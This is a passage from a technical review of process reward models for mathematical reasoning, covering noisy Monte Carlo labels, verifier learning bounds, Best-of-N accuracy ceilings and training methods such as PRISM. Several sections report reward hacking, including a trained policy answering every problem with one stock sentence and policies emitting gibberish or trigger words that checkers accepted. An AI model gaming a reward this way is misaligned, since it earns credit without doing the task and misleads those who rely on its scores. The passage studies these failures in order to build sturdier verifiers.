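If each continuation from a flawed step has probability $q = 0.1$ of reaching the correct answer, at least one of eight continuations reaches it 57% of the time, and the flawed step gets the label "correct". Doubling the number of continuations raises this to 81%, so more sampling makes this kind of mislabelling worse. On hard problems, the opposite mistake becomes likely. If the policy completes a sound prefix successfully only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail in 66% of cases and the sound step gets the label "wrong".

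*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses the same hard rule "regardless of false positives". To save computation, it finds the first error by binary search, testing the middle of the solution and continuing in the half that should contain the error. A wrong label at the midpoint sends the search into the wrong half. In the school example, if one continuation from the division goes back and recovers $x=3$, the search accepts the division and looks for the error in the last two lines.

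The noise in Monte Carlo labels is considerable, and *SCAN* (2025) treats it as one of the method's two main obstacles, along with the amount of computing required. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard Monte Carlo labels with human ones on a subset of the PRM800K test data. The two agreed on 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations. Larger models did not help. A general Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 66.5%. A plausible reason is that a stronger model fails less often after a sound step but also recovers more often from a wrong one.

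Zhang and colleagues tested how labels affect a PRM by training the same 7-billion-parameter model with labels from several sources and evaluating each version on ProcessBench. The table shows scores, in percent, on the easiest and hardest parts of the benchmark.

| Source of labels | GSM8K: first error found | GSM8K: sound solutions accepted | Omni-MATH: first error found | Omni-MATH: sound solutions accepted |
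|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 53.1 | 95.3 | 29.8 | 86.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 44.0 | 99.0 | 22.3 | 95.4 |
| Monte Carlo, Zhang and colleagues' data | 62.3 | 91.2 | 12.1 | 54.4 |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 46.4 | 95.9 | 4.0 | 95.0 |

The cleanest comparison is between the judge's labels and Zhang and colleagues' Monte Carlo labels, because both cover the same 860,000 solutions. The PRM trained on the Monte Carlo labels did better on grade-school problems. On Omni-MATH, though, it found about half as many errors as the PRM trained on the judge's labels and rejected nearly half of the sound solutions, as one would expect if its training labels marked some wrong steps as correct and some correct steps as wrong. The other two rows use different solutions, so the labels may not account for all of the difference.

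Flawed positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, test the mechanism more directly because Monte Carlo labelling tends to mark them as correct. Of the 259 flawed positives in ProcessBench's Omni-MATH subset, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the wrong step in 1.2%, while the PRM trained on human labels found it in 28.2%.

Xie and colleagues added causal evidence by correcting a PRM's training labels. They used a language model to look for continuations that reached the right answer by explicitly revising the step being labelled, and counted those continuations as failures. They then trained one PRM on the original labels and another on the corrected ones. The PRM trained on corrected labels found the first error in 55.6% of flawed GSM8K solutions, up from 33.2%, and in 20.8% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions, up from 12.9%. Acceptance of sound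 solutions rose by less than two percentage points on both datasets. Counting those continuations as successes had evidently trained the PRM to accept wrong steps.

Zhang and colleagues tried requiring more than one successful continuation before labelling a step correct. As they raised the required share in increments of one eighth, both ProcessBench scores and Best-of-8 accuracy declined, probably because a stricter rule mislabels too many sound steps on hard problems.

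Noisy labels can't be the whole explanation either. Even the PRM trained on human labels failed to find the first error in 47% of the flawed GSM8K solutions and 70% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones.

### Consistency instead of correctness

A PRM might also learn to recognise solutions whose steps fit together well, as the four lines on the school equation do, without checking whether each step is valid.

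Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this idea by altering the input to reward models. They removed the question, replaced its numbers with random ones, swapped it for another problem's question, or cut out part of the solution. They then measured how much each change shifted the scores, using 32 solutions per question. Removing the question shifted scores the least. Changing the numbers shifted them much more, especially on GSM8K, and so did cutting the second half of the solution. Removing only the question also changed the ranking of solutions to the same problem the least.

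Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess coherence, but their Best-of-N results support a weaker conclusion. When a small PRM from Skywork chose among 16 answers, average accuracy was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. Accuracy without any selection was 64.4%, so removing the question eliminated about a fifth of the PRM's gain. When an outcome model built on Llama chose among eight answers, accuracy rose from 24.8% without selection to 35.2% with the question, but only to 32.2% without it, a loss of nearly 30% of the gain. Pairing solutions with the wrong questions reduced the outcome model's accuracy to 24.0%, slightly worse than no selection.

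The question may also matter little for the innocent reason that a solution usually repeats most of it. The first line of the school example contains the whole equation in factored form, so a careful reader could object to the division without seeing the original problem. That reader would miss the word "all" in "find all real solutions", but would still see that the last line claims to give the only solution.

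The experiments show that these models detect mismatches between the numbers in a question and its solution. None of the changes introduces an invalid step into an otherwise consistent solution, so the experiments don't test whether the models would detect one. Xu and colleagues also tested only two families of reward models and used only the final step's score. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Llama-based PRMs in one of those families follow Math-Shepherd's training method. Some of the reliance on consistency may therefore come from Monte Carlo labels, which reward whatever tends to precede a right answer.

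### Errors that the training data do not contain

Training data, like benchmarks, go out of date as policies improve, because newer policies stop making some of the mistakes in the data and make others that the PRM has rarely or never seen. PRM800K dates from 2023, and the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on it finds a smaller share of errors the further the test problems are from MATH: 48.0% on MATH itself, 35.7% on OlympiadBench and 29.8% on Omni-MATH. But the harder sets differ in their problems as well as their errors, so these figures don't show how much of the decline comes from unfamiliar mistakes.

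Agrawal and colleagues kept the problems fixed and changed the model that generated the solutions. They trained their own PRM, PRISM, to rank steps. Its advantage over the Qwen PRM was larger when choosing among solutions from a Llama model than among those from a Qwen model, which suggests that the Qwen PRM was weaker on solutions from another model family. However, this comparison uses best-of-N accuracy, which measures error detection only indirectly.

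Learning theory gives a clearer reason to expect supervised reward models to miss subtle errors. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) models a verifier as a function that takes a problem and a prefix of a solution, and outputs yes or no for the latest step. The learner receives solutions drawn at random from a fixed distribution $D$, each labelled with its first error, and chooses a verifier from a set $H$. The paper assumes that $H$ contains a perfect verifier and that the labels come from it.

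The learner picks any verifier that makes no mistake on the training solutions. A verifier that errs on at least a share $\epsilon$ of $D$ passes $m$ random solutions without a mistake with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^m$. Adding up this risk over all of $H$ shows that

$$m = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

solutions are enough to keep the error below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a million possible verifiers, an error of 5% and a confidence of 99%, this is about 370 labelled solutions. Squaring the number of verifiers to a trillion raises it only to about 645. For infinite sets, the paper gives a similar bound in which $\ln|H|$ becomes the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the verifiers can produce, multiplied by the logarithm of the solution length.

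Meeting this modest requirement bounds only the verifier's average error over $D$. If 3% of the solutions in $D$ contain a subtle flaw, a verifier with a 5% error rate may miss all of them. The guarantee also covers only new solutions drawn from $D$, and Balcan and colleagues point out that using the verifier can break this condition. If the verifier reports an error in the second step of a solution, the policy will rewrite that step and try again until the verifier accepts. The final version no longer comes from $D$, and each attempt is another chance for the verifier to miss an error.

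A stronger goal is called trustable verification. For most problems, the verifier must reject every faulty solution, whoever or whatever wrote it. How difficult this is depends on how many correct solutions a problem has.

If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees all of them, the number of training problems stays the same as in the formula above. But each problem needs far more examples, because the learner needs a negative example for every way a step can depart from a correct solution. For a four-step solution and a vocabulary of 1,000 possible steps, that is nearly 4,000 negative examples, and ordinary mathematical prose has vastly more possible steps. The verifier also rejects any solution that is not on the approved list. If the list contained only the factoring method for the school equation, the verifier would reject a sound solution by the quadratic formula.

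When the vocabulary is small and there is one approved solution, a verifier that accepts only the steps of that solution is about as hard to learn as a solver. This is because one could generate the solution by trying every possible next step and keeping the one the verifier accepts.

Most problems have many correct solutions, but the training data may include only one per problem, chosen at random. For this case, Balcan and colleagues give an algorithm that accepts a solution only if every verifier consistent with the training data accepts it. It never accepts a faulty solution, because the perfect verifier is always one of these verifiers. But to accept at least a share $1-\eta$ of the correct solutions on most problems, their bound requires a number of examples proportional to $|H|$ instead of its logarithm. With the same million verifiers, 5% of problems allowed to fall short and $\eta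 = 0.1$, the bound is about 139 million solutions.

That number may be larger than necessary, but the dependence on $|H|$ is unavoidable in the worst case. To show this, Balcan and colleagues divide all possible solutions to one problem into $|H|$ groups, exactly one of which is faulty. Each verifier rejects a different group. A correct solution shows only that its own group isn't the faulty one, so the learner has to see a large share of the groups before it can safely accept the rest. With a million groups, no learner can reliably reject all faulty solutions and accept half of the correct ones after seeing 250,000 examples or fewer.

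Some large sets of verifiers can be learned from relatively few examples. Suppose that each verifier accepts only solutions built from its own subset of $n$ axioms. There are $2^n$ such verifiers, but the learner needs a number of examples proportional only to $n$, because each correct solution shows that every axiom it uses is allowed. Natural-language reasoning has no obvious equivalent to these axioms. For example, whether "divide both sides by $x-3$" is allowed depends on what the argument has already established about $x$.

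Supervised training of a PRM commonly resembles the weaker setting, usually with noisier labels than the theorem assumes. The bounds are far too loose to estimate how many examples a network with billions of parameters would need, but they do explain how a PRM can perform well on solutions like those in its training data and still accept errors from a different policy. Even the guarantee for trustable verification assumes that new problems come from the same source as the training problems, so it would not cover research manuscripts if the verifier were trained on competition problems.

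## What happens when a flawed score selects answers or trains a model?

In Best-of-N selection, a false positive can displace a correct answer, and drawing more samples adds wrong solutions as well as correct ones. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to raise the score, so a mistake that the reward model only occasionally fails to catch can become one that the policy makes all the time.

### The ceiling on Best-of-N

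Agrawal and colleagues work out the cost to selection in a simple case. The reward model gives each whole solution a 1 or a 0, the $N$ solutions are independent draws from the policy, and the selector picks at random among those that score 1. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's solutions that are correct, $a$ the false-positive rate and $b$ the false-negative rate. A random solution then scores 1 with probability

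$$q = p(1-b) + (1-p)a.$$

At least one of the $N$ solutions scores 1 with probability $1-(1-q)^N$, and a share $p(1-b)/q$ of the accepted solutions are correct. Leaving aside the rare case in which the reward model rejects everything, the accuracy of the selected answer is

$$\left[1-(1-q)^N\right]\frac{p(1-b)}{q}.$$

The bracket tends to 1 as $N$ grows. With no false negatives, accuracy therefore tends to

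$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)a},$$

which is below 1 whenever $a$ is above zero. If 30% of the policy's solutions are correct and the reward model accepts 69% of the wrong ones, the ceiling is about 38%. Three samples already bring accuracy within half a point of it, so a hundred would be a waste of computing power. Cutting the false-positive rate to 47% raises the ceiling to about 48%.

If the reward model makes only false negatives ($a = 0$), the formula becomes $1-(1-p(1-b))^N$, which instead tends to 1 as $N$ grows. A reward model that rejects half of the correct solutions and all of the wrong ones gets 80% at $N=10$ and 96% at $N=20$. A perfect one would reach 97% at $N=10$, so the false negatives roughly double the number of samples required.

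Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false negatives merely delay convergence, but their proof covers only the case without false positives. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the ceiling with both kinds of error. In terms of odds, it is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-b}{a}.$$

A reward model that becomes stricter with both correct and flawed reasoning lowers both $a$ and $1-b$, and this helps only if $a$ falls proportionally more. The 69% and 47% above are the error rates of Qwen's PRM and of PRISM, Agrawal and colleagues' PRM. PRISM also rejects more correct steps than Qwen's PRM does. If we include both models' false negatives, the ceilings are 37% and 44%, so the improvement shrinks from ten points to seven.

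A flawed reward model limits accuracy most on hard problems, where few of the policy's solutions are correct. Suppose a reward model accepts every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones. If 30% of the policy's solutions are correct, about 10% of the accepted ones are wrong. If 1% are correct, 83% of the accepted ones are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) similarly argues that, when collecting training data, the more attempts a model needs before one passes the verifier, the more likely the passing solution is a false positive.

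### Why measured error rates do not give the ceiling directly

The 69% and 47% are rates for single steps, but the formula needs rates for whole solutions. Suppose a solution passes only if every step passes, and the PRM errs independently at each step. At the Qwen PRM's rates, a ten-step solution passes 62% of the time if it is sound, 45% if it has one wrong step, and 24% if it has three. With $p=0.3$, the ceiling is 37% if every flawed solution has one wrong step and 53% if each has three. Independence is doubtful, since a PRM that misses the division by $x-3$ will probably accept the lines that follow from it. The step rates are also for PRMBench's planted errors, not natural ones.

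Problems also differ in difficulty, which lowers the ceiling. Suppose the policy solves half the problems 60% of the time and never solves the other half, so $p$ still averages 0.3. With $a=0.47$, the ceiling is 76% on the first half and zero on the second, for an average of 38% instead of 48%. Real policies are often this uneven. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average, which would give it a 96% chance of at least one success in ten tries if all problems were equally hard. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

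*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows the effect in an experiment on 512 GSM8K questions with 32 samples each, where 20.9% of the samples were correct. Selection with a perfect verifier gave 77.2% accuracy. Flipping a random 10% of the verdicts lowered accuracy to 53.1%, and flipping 30% lowered it to 28.7%, well below the 45.5% from a majority vote with no verifier. With the average $p$, the formula predicts 70% and 38%. Because the flips were random, the shortfall is probably due to uneven difficulty across the questions. A verifier that checked only the response's format got 21.3%, about the same as picking at random.

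Most reward models give graded scores, and the selector takes the highest. Iyengar shows that, as more solutions are sampled, accuracy tends to the share of correct solutions at the very top of the score range. That share can be much higher or lower than the share among all solutions scoring above 0.5. With heavy sampling, a few badly overrated errors therefore matter more than many that score slightly too high. Suppose 30% of solutions are correct and score 0.90, 69% are wrong and score 0.80, and the remaining 1% are wrong but score 0.99. Best-of-8 picks a correct solution 87% of the time, but Best-of-100 does so only 37% of the time, because 100 samples usually include at least one of the wrong solutions that score 0.99.

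### How training amplifies an overrated step

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the policy maximises its reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before training. Agrawal and colleagues use the known solution to this problem:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}.$$

Here $y$ is a possible next step, $r(y)$ its reward, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty and $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the reward is in an exponent, a small overestimate can have a large effect. Suppose that, after factoring the school equation, the reference policy divides by $x-3$ 30% of the time and otherwise moves everything to one side, which is sound. If the PRM scores the division 0.90 and the sound step 0.80, and $\beta = 0.05$, the odds of dividing rise by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$,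 and the trained policy divides 76% of the time. With a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.02$, it divides 98% of the time.

Only the difference between the two scores matters. If the PRM gave both steps 0.90, the policy would still divide 30% of the time. A PRM that gives sound and flawed steps the same high score therefore makes the error neither more nor less common.

Training can also make rare behaviour common, which selection cannot do. If the policy writes a particular text once in a thousand attempts, and that text scores 1.0 when everything else scores 0.5, best-of-8 would encounter it in 0.8% of cases. At $\beta = 0.05$, the formula gives it a probability of 96%. Actual training stops short of this optimum and has to sample the text before it can reinforce it, but it moves the probability in the same direction.

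Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group with scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.84, the last response gets an advantage of about 1.7, the same as it would get with a score of 1.0. When the responses are of similar quality, a slightly higher score for a flawed one can therefore affect training as much as a much higher score would.

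### What "Reward Under Attack" found

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested how PRMs respond to controlled edits and then trained policies on the PRMs' scores. They built PRM-BiasBench, which extends ProcessBench with eight kinds of edit. GPT-4o made the edits and checked that they worked as intended, and the team inspected by hand any pair whose score changed by more than 0.5. The table gives the mean change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM.

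| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer wording | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter wording | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| False assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The first four edits leave the reasoning intact, and both PRMs' scores barely change, as they should. Of the edits, inserting a false assumption comes closest to introducing a subtle flaw. One example adds the words "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a solution about remainders. After such insertions, the changes in the score from Qwen's PRM cluster near −1 and near 0, with most near −1. If every change were exactly −1 or 0, a mean of −0.78 would imply that about a fifth of the insertions had no effect.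 The score from Skywork's PRM barely changes on average. The row for swapped questions is less reliable because its means don't match the paper's text, which describes typical drops of about 0.8 for Skywork and almost none for Qwen.

Tiwari and colleagues also attacked the scorers directly, searching for token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The results ranged from near-total success on a small PRM to failure on Qwen's PRM.

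The training runs used GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and its only reward was a PRM's score. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one of the year's thirty problems. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first hundred training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

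That sentence contains no error, so the Qwen PRM did not misjudge it. Tiwari and colleagues set the reward to the minimum of the step scores and did not require an answer, so a response with one harmless step got the full reward. This failure is easy to produce, but it comes from using an error detector to measure success, and it would happen even with a PRM that detected errors perfectly.

The Skywork run is closer to the problem of flawed reasoning that reads well. On 2025 AIME problems, which were not used in training, the average score was 0.246 for the original policy's solutions and 0.641 for the trained policy's. When the team rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, their average fell to 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on wording. The team did not rephrase the original policy's solutions, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes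 from the rephrasing itself. The other 57% of the gain may not reflect better reasoning either, since accuracy stayed near zero. It could come from features that survive rephrasing, such as the number of steps.

### Are PRMs "fluency detectors"?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are fluency detectors rather than verifiers of reasoning. Some of their own results are evidence against this as a general description. An inserted false assumption is as fluent as the text around it, yet Qwen's PRM lowers the score by 0.78 on average. Changing the numbers in the question leaves the solution's text unchanged, but lowers its score by 0.85 with Qwen and 0.45 with Skywork. The description fits Skywork's response to false assumptions much better. The evidence also covers only three PRMs from two families.

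The training runs are also weak evidence, but for a different reason. The policy was small and could solve almost none of the problems at the start, so there were hardly any correct solutions to reward. When $p$ is close to zero, the Best-of-N formula implies that nearly everything a verifier accepts is wrong, even if its false-positive rate is low. The runs show that optimising a policy against a PRM's score exploits the score's weaknesses, but they can't show whether a policy that could produce correct solutions would have learned to produce flawed ones instead.

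There is some evidence from a policy that was more capable before training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one of them, *VeriGate* (2026), Agrawal, Liu and Huang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a PRM's score as the outcome reward. According to the review, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16%. The PRISM paper reports the same 31.16% for a policy trained on the Qwen PRM's scores, and 42.53% for one trained on PRISM's. If these are the same experiment, using PRISM, which has fewer false positives, recovered only a little over a quarter of the lost accuracy.

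*VeriGate* limits the harm from a PRM's biases by comparing final answers with a key and using the PRM only when every sampled answer is wrong. The key alone would then give all the responses the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing from them. The method doesn't remove the PRM's biases, and it requires an answer key.

### Checkers that write and checkers that only score

It may matter whether a verifier writes an analysis. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied models that compare a final answer with a known one, for example to recognise that 45° equals $\pi/4$. Fine-tuning a generative checker with 1.5 billion parameters raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on cases that a rule-based program had rejected. The researchers then used the checker as part of the reward for a 7-billion-parameter policy. After about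 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply, but the scores from GPT-4o, the reference judge, did not. The policy had learned to output a lone "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the checker accepted. Without fine-tuning, the checker was less accurate but caused no such failure.

The team then tried thirteen kinds of deceptive answer on a range of checkers. Some generative checkers failed badly. One small mathematics model accepted 77.9% of wrong answers that came with an explanation. Two versions of xVerify, which gives a verdict without any analysis, accepted at most 1.1% in each of the six categories that the paper highlights. In a training run with the larger version, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues suggest that deceptive text can steer a checker's written analysis, so checkers that give only a verdict are harder to mislead.

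That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the checkers also differ in size and training data. One generative checker, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted only 1.2% of the deceptive answers on average. The task is much easier than judging reasoning, because the checker is given the correct answer. The PRMs that Tiwari and colleagues exploited also output only scores, so omitting the analysis evidently does not protect a model that has to judge steps without a reference answer.

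### Random errors and exploitable ones

Gupta and Joshi's main conclusion is that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. Suppose first that the errors are random. With $r^*$ as the correct reward (1 or 0), the expected reward is

$$a + (1-a-b)\,r^*.$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant $a$. The advantage of correct responses over wrong ones is multiplied by $J = 1-a-b$, so if $J$ is positive, the model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the review describes, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions gives $J = 0.2$. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a set of MATH problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Random noise was much more harmful to selection in the GSM8K experiment, where flipping 30% of the verdicts eliminated most of the benefit. Training averages the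 noise over thousands of questions, while selection relies on the verdicts for one question. Other training runs tolerated less noise, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

If the Qwen PRM's step errors were random, its $J$ would be about 0.26, high enough for training. But if an error depends on a recognisable feature of the response, a policy can learn to produce that feature repeatedly. In controlled tests by Egashira and colleagues, also covered in the review, training with a checker that wrongly rewarded the trigger "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. The damage depended on how often the policy initially produced a trigger and how much extra reward the trigger earned. The policy did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time.

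Subtle mathematical flaws probably meet the first condition, because policies already make them. Whether they earn extra reward should depend on whether the policy can solve the problem. A policy that can solve the school equation soundly gains little by dividing by $x-3$, unless the PRM scores the division higher. On a problem it can't solve, a plausible flawed argument may be the only answer that scores well. This is an inference, since the exploits in the review are mostly cruder, such as stock openings, empty outputs and overwritten tests.

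The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 reviewed studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Many of the studies concern answer checkers or software tests, and only a few concern PRMs. Gupta and Joshi add that error rates measured before training may not hold during training. They cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

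## Do harder examples, ranking losses and cleaner labels help?

Developers can try to make a PRM less lenient by changing its training examples, loss or labels, while still having it score each step. Agrawal and colleagues changed the examples and the loss to build their PRM, PRISM. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B further on pairs of possible next steps, one correct and one wrong, that share the same question and earlier steps.

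### How PRISM ranks steps

The team built about 26,000 pairs from the human labels in PRM800K. In the school example, a pair might consist of dividing by $x-3$ and moving everything to one side, both directly after the factoring. With $m = r^+ - r^-$ as the margin between the scores of the correct and the wrong step, the pairwise loss described earlier and its gradient are

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L} = -\sigma(-m)\,\nabla m.$$

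Each update widens the margin, and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ makes the update larger when the wrong step outranks the correct one. The effect is mild because scores between 0 and 1 keep the factor between 0.27 (for a perfectly ranked pair) and 0.73 (for a completely reversed one).

The shape of the scoring function also works against the method's purpose. The score is a logistic function of the network's raw output, so it barely changes near 0 and 1. If the loss uses these scores, as the paper's definition of the margin implies, its gradient with respect to the wrong step's raw output is $\sigma(-m)\,r^-(1-r^-)$. When both steps score 0.99, this gradient is about 0.005, whereas the cross-entropy gradient is 0.99, about 200 times as large. The ranking loss therefore does little to correct the errors that a PRM accepts most confidently.

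To get more pairs, Agrawal and colleagues took later steps from the same solution and treated them as wrong next steps. A sound solution to the school equation might collect the terms as $x^2-5x+6=0$, factor this into $(x-2)(x-3)=0$ and conclude that $x=2$ or $x=3$. After the terms are collected, the factoring is the correct next step and the conclusion serves as the hard negative. This raised the total to about 220,000 pairs without new labelling. Agrawal and colleagues argue that later steps make better negatives than steps from other problems, which are too easy to spot, or artificially altered steps, which may contain traces of the editing.

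Training then moves from pairs with large margins to pairs with small ones. It starts with about 75,000 pairs with a margin above 0.5, followed by 23,500 with margins from 0.3 to 0.5, 23,500 from 0.2 to 0.3, and 10,000 from 0.1 to 0.2. These total 132,000, so PRISM never uses about 88,000 of the pairs. Agrawal and colleagues discard pairs that the PRM ranks the wrong way round because they consider them too hard to learn from reliably. But these pairs include the most harmful errors. If the PRM scores the division 0.90 and the sound step 0.80, PRISM drops the pair, even though reinforcement learning amplifies this kind of ranking.

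The counts also give reason to doubt that the added negatives are hard. Only 12,000 of the 26,000 labelled pairs, or 46%, passed the same selection. If those 12,000 are among the 132,000, about 62% of the added pairs passed, so the PRM already separated the later steps from the correct ones more often than it separated the labelled errors.

### Results on planted errors

The table shows what each change contributed on PRMBench, in percent.

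| Further training of the Qwen PRM | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 95.4 | 63.0 |
| Cross-entropy, 132,000 pairs | 67.0 | 94.0 | 63.5 |
| Ranking loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1 | 92.4 | 65.6 |
| Ranking loss, 12,000 pairs, curriculum | 60.6 | 92.8 | 66.1 |
| PRISM (ranking loss, 132,000 pairs, curriculum) | 47.1 | 87.3 | 70.1 |

PRISM accepts far fewer wrong steps than the original PRM, but also fewer correct ones. Balanced accuracy rose by seven points, so PRISM distinguishes the two better on this benchmark and isn't just stricter. The extra pairs made almost no difference with cross-entropy but a large one with the ranking loss. The curriculum added half a point in the only comparison that isolates it. The recipe also worked on ReasonEval-7B, where the share of wrong steps accepted fell from 78.8% to 61.7% and the share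 of correct steps accepted fell from 95.5% to 86.4%.

### Steps that are true but too early

The conclusion that $x=2$ or $x=3$ follows from $x^2-5x+6=0$ by factoring, so its only fault as a next step is that it comes too early. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a later step may be correct on its own, but they count it as invalid at that point. A PRM could learn to reject such steps without checking any mathematics, for example by detecting that a step refers to something the solution hasn't introduced yet. That shortcut would not help it catch the division by $x-3$, which comes at a natural point and uses only the line before it.

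These negatives still have some merit. A claim made before its support has been given is an unjustified inference, and a PRM that detects missing support might also detect a missing condition.

On PRMBench, PRISM raised the score for circular reasoning from 55.0 to 66.0, for missing conditions from 57.7 to 62.4, and for redundant steps from 49.1 to 53.5. The average over the four categories of unsound steps stayed at 71.0. The PRM seems to have learned more about whether a step belongs at that point than about whether it is false. PRISM's later stages can't be the main reason, because training on the 12,000 labelled pairs alone had already raised the score for circular reasoning to 63.2. One possible reason is that the team also used PRM800K's neutral labels, which cover steps that are valid but misleading. The improvement on missing conditions is the most encouraging result for detecting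 subtle flaws, though it is small.

### Natural errors and downstream use

PRISM's advantage nearly disappears on ProcessBench, where the errors are natural. The table compares the original PRM with PRISM after three of the four curriculum rounds. (The Omni-MATH row assumes that the paper printed two of its columns in the wrong order.)

| Part of ProcessBench | First error found | Sound solutions accepted | Harmonic mean |
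|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.0 → 73.4 | 96.4 → 93.8 | 81.8 → 82.4 |
| MATH | 67.0 → 72.6 | 91.1 → 82.0 | 77.2 → 77.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 54.6 → 58.5 | 85.5 → 72.6 | 66.7 → 64.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 54.8 → 57.8 | 83.4 → 72.6 | 66.1 → 64.8 |

PRISM finds a few more errors, but on the harder problems it rejects many more sound solutions. Raising the original PRM's threshold might have much the same effect. The paper's abstract claims a better F1 score on both benchmarks, but on ProcessBench only the GSM8K score improved. PRMBench is also closer to PRISM's training data, since the benchmark's solutions and PRISM's training pairs both come from PRM800K.

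Agrawal and colleagues report gains over the original PRM of up to 33% in Best-of-N and up to 22% in guided beam search, which uses the PRM to choose which partial solutions to continue. These maximum gains warrant some caution because the MATH tests used only 100 problems, and the final answer came from a vote weighted by each solution's score, which gave common answers an advantage regardless of the PRM's quality.

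PRISM's scores gave mixed results as a training reward. On GSM8K, using them in place of the original PRM's scores seems to have recovered only part of the accuracy lost in training. On problems from the AMC, a school competition, the policy trained on PRISM's scores reached 9.6%, against 3.6% with the original PRM's, which would be 8 and 3 correct answers out of 83. The PRISM-trained policy did slightly better on MATH-500 and slightly worse on two other sets, and neither policy solved any AIME problem. Fewer false positives evidently reduced the damage from training on a PRM's scores, but did not make those scores a good reward.

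### Correcting labels that credit a later recovery

PRISM depends on human labels, whereas a method that Xie and colleagues proposed in January 2026 cleans Monte Carlo labels. They generated 128,000 solutions, with about a million steps in total, and sampled eight continuations from each step. The method's first stage is the filter described earlier, which counts a continuation as a failure if it reached the right answer by revising the step in question. A small general model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judged whether a continuation had done this.

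If only one of the eight continuations from the division by $x-3$ goes back and finds $x=3$, the filter changes the division's hard label from "correct" to "wrong". But if the question asks for the smallest real solution, the continuations reach 2 without revising anything, and the division keeps its "correct" label. The filter also can't fix the "wrong" label on a sound step whose continuations all failed.

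Filtering raised agreement with human labels only from 61–67% of steps to 67–69%, so about three labels in ten were still wrong. The second stage therefore uses the PRM to correct its own training data. After a first round of training, the PRM scores every step again, and where its score $r$ differs from the label $y$ by more than a threshold $\delta$, the score becomes the new label:

$$y_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r-y| > \delta \\ y & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

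With $\delta = 0.5$, a step labelled 1 but scored 0.2 gets the label 0.2, while one scored 0.7 keeps its label of 1. The team then trains the PRM on the new labels and repeats the process. This works if the PRM has learned enough from the good labels to recognise the bad ones. It doesn't directly help with errors that both the label and the PRM treat as correct, and subtle flaws are more likely than glaring ones to be among them.

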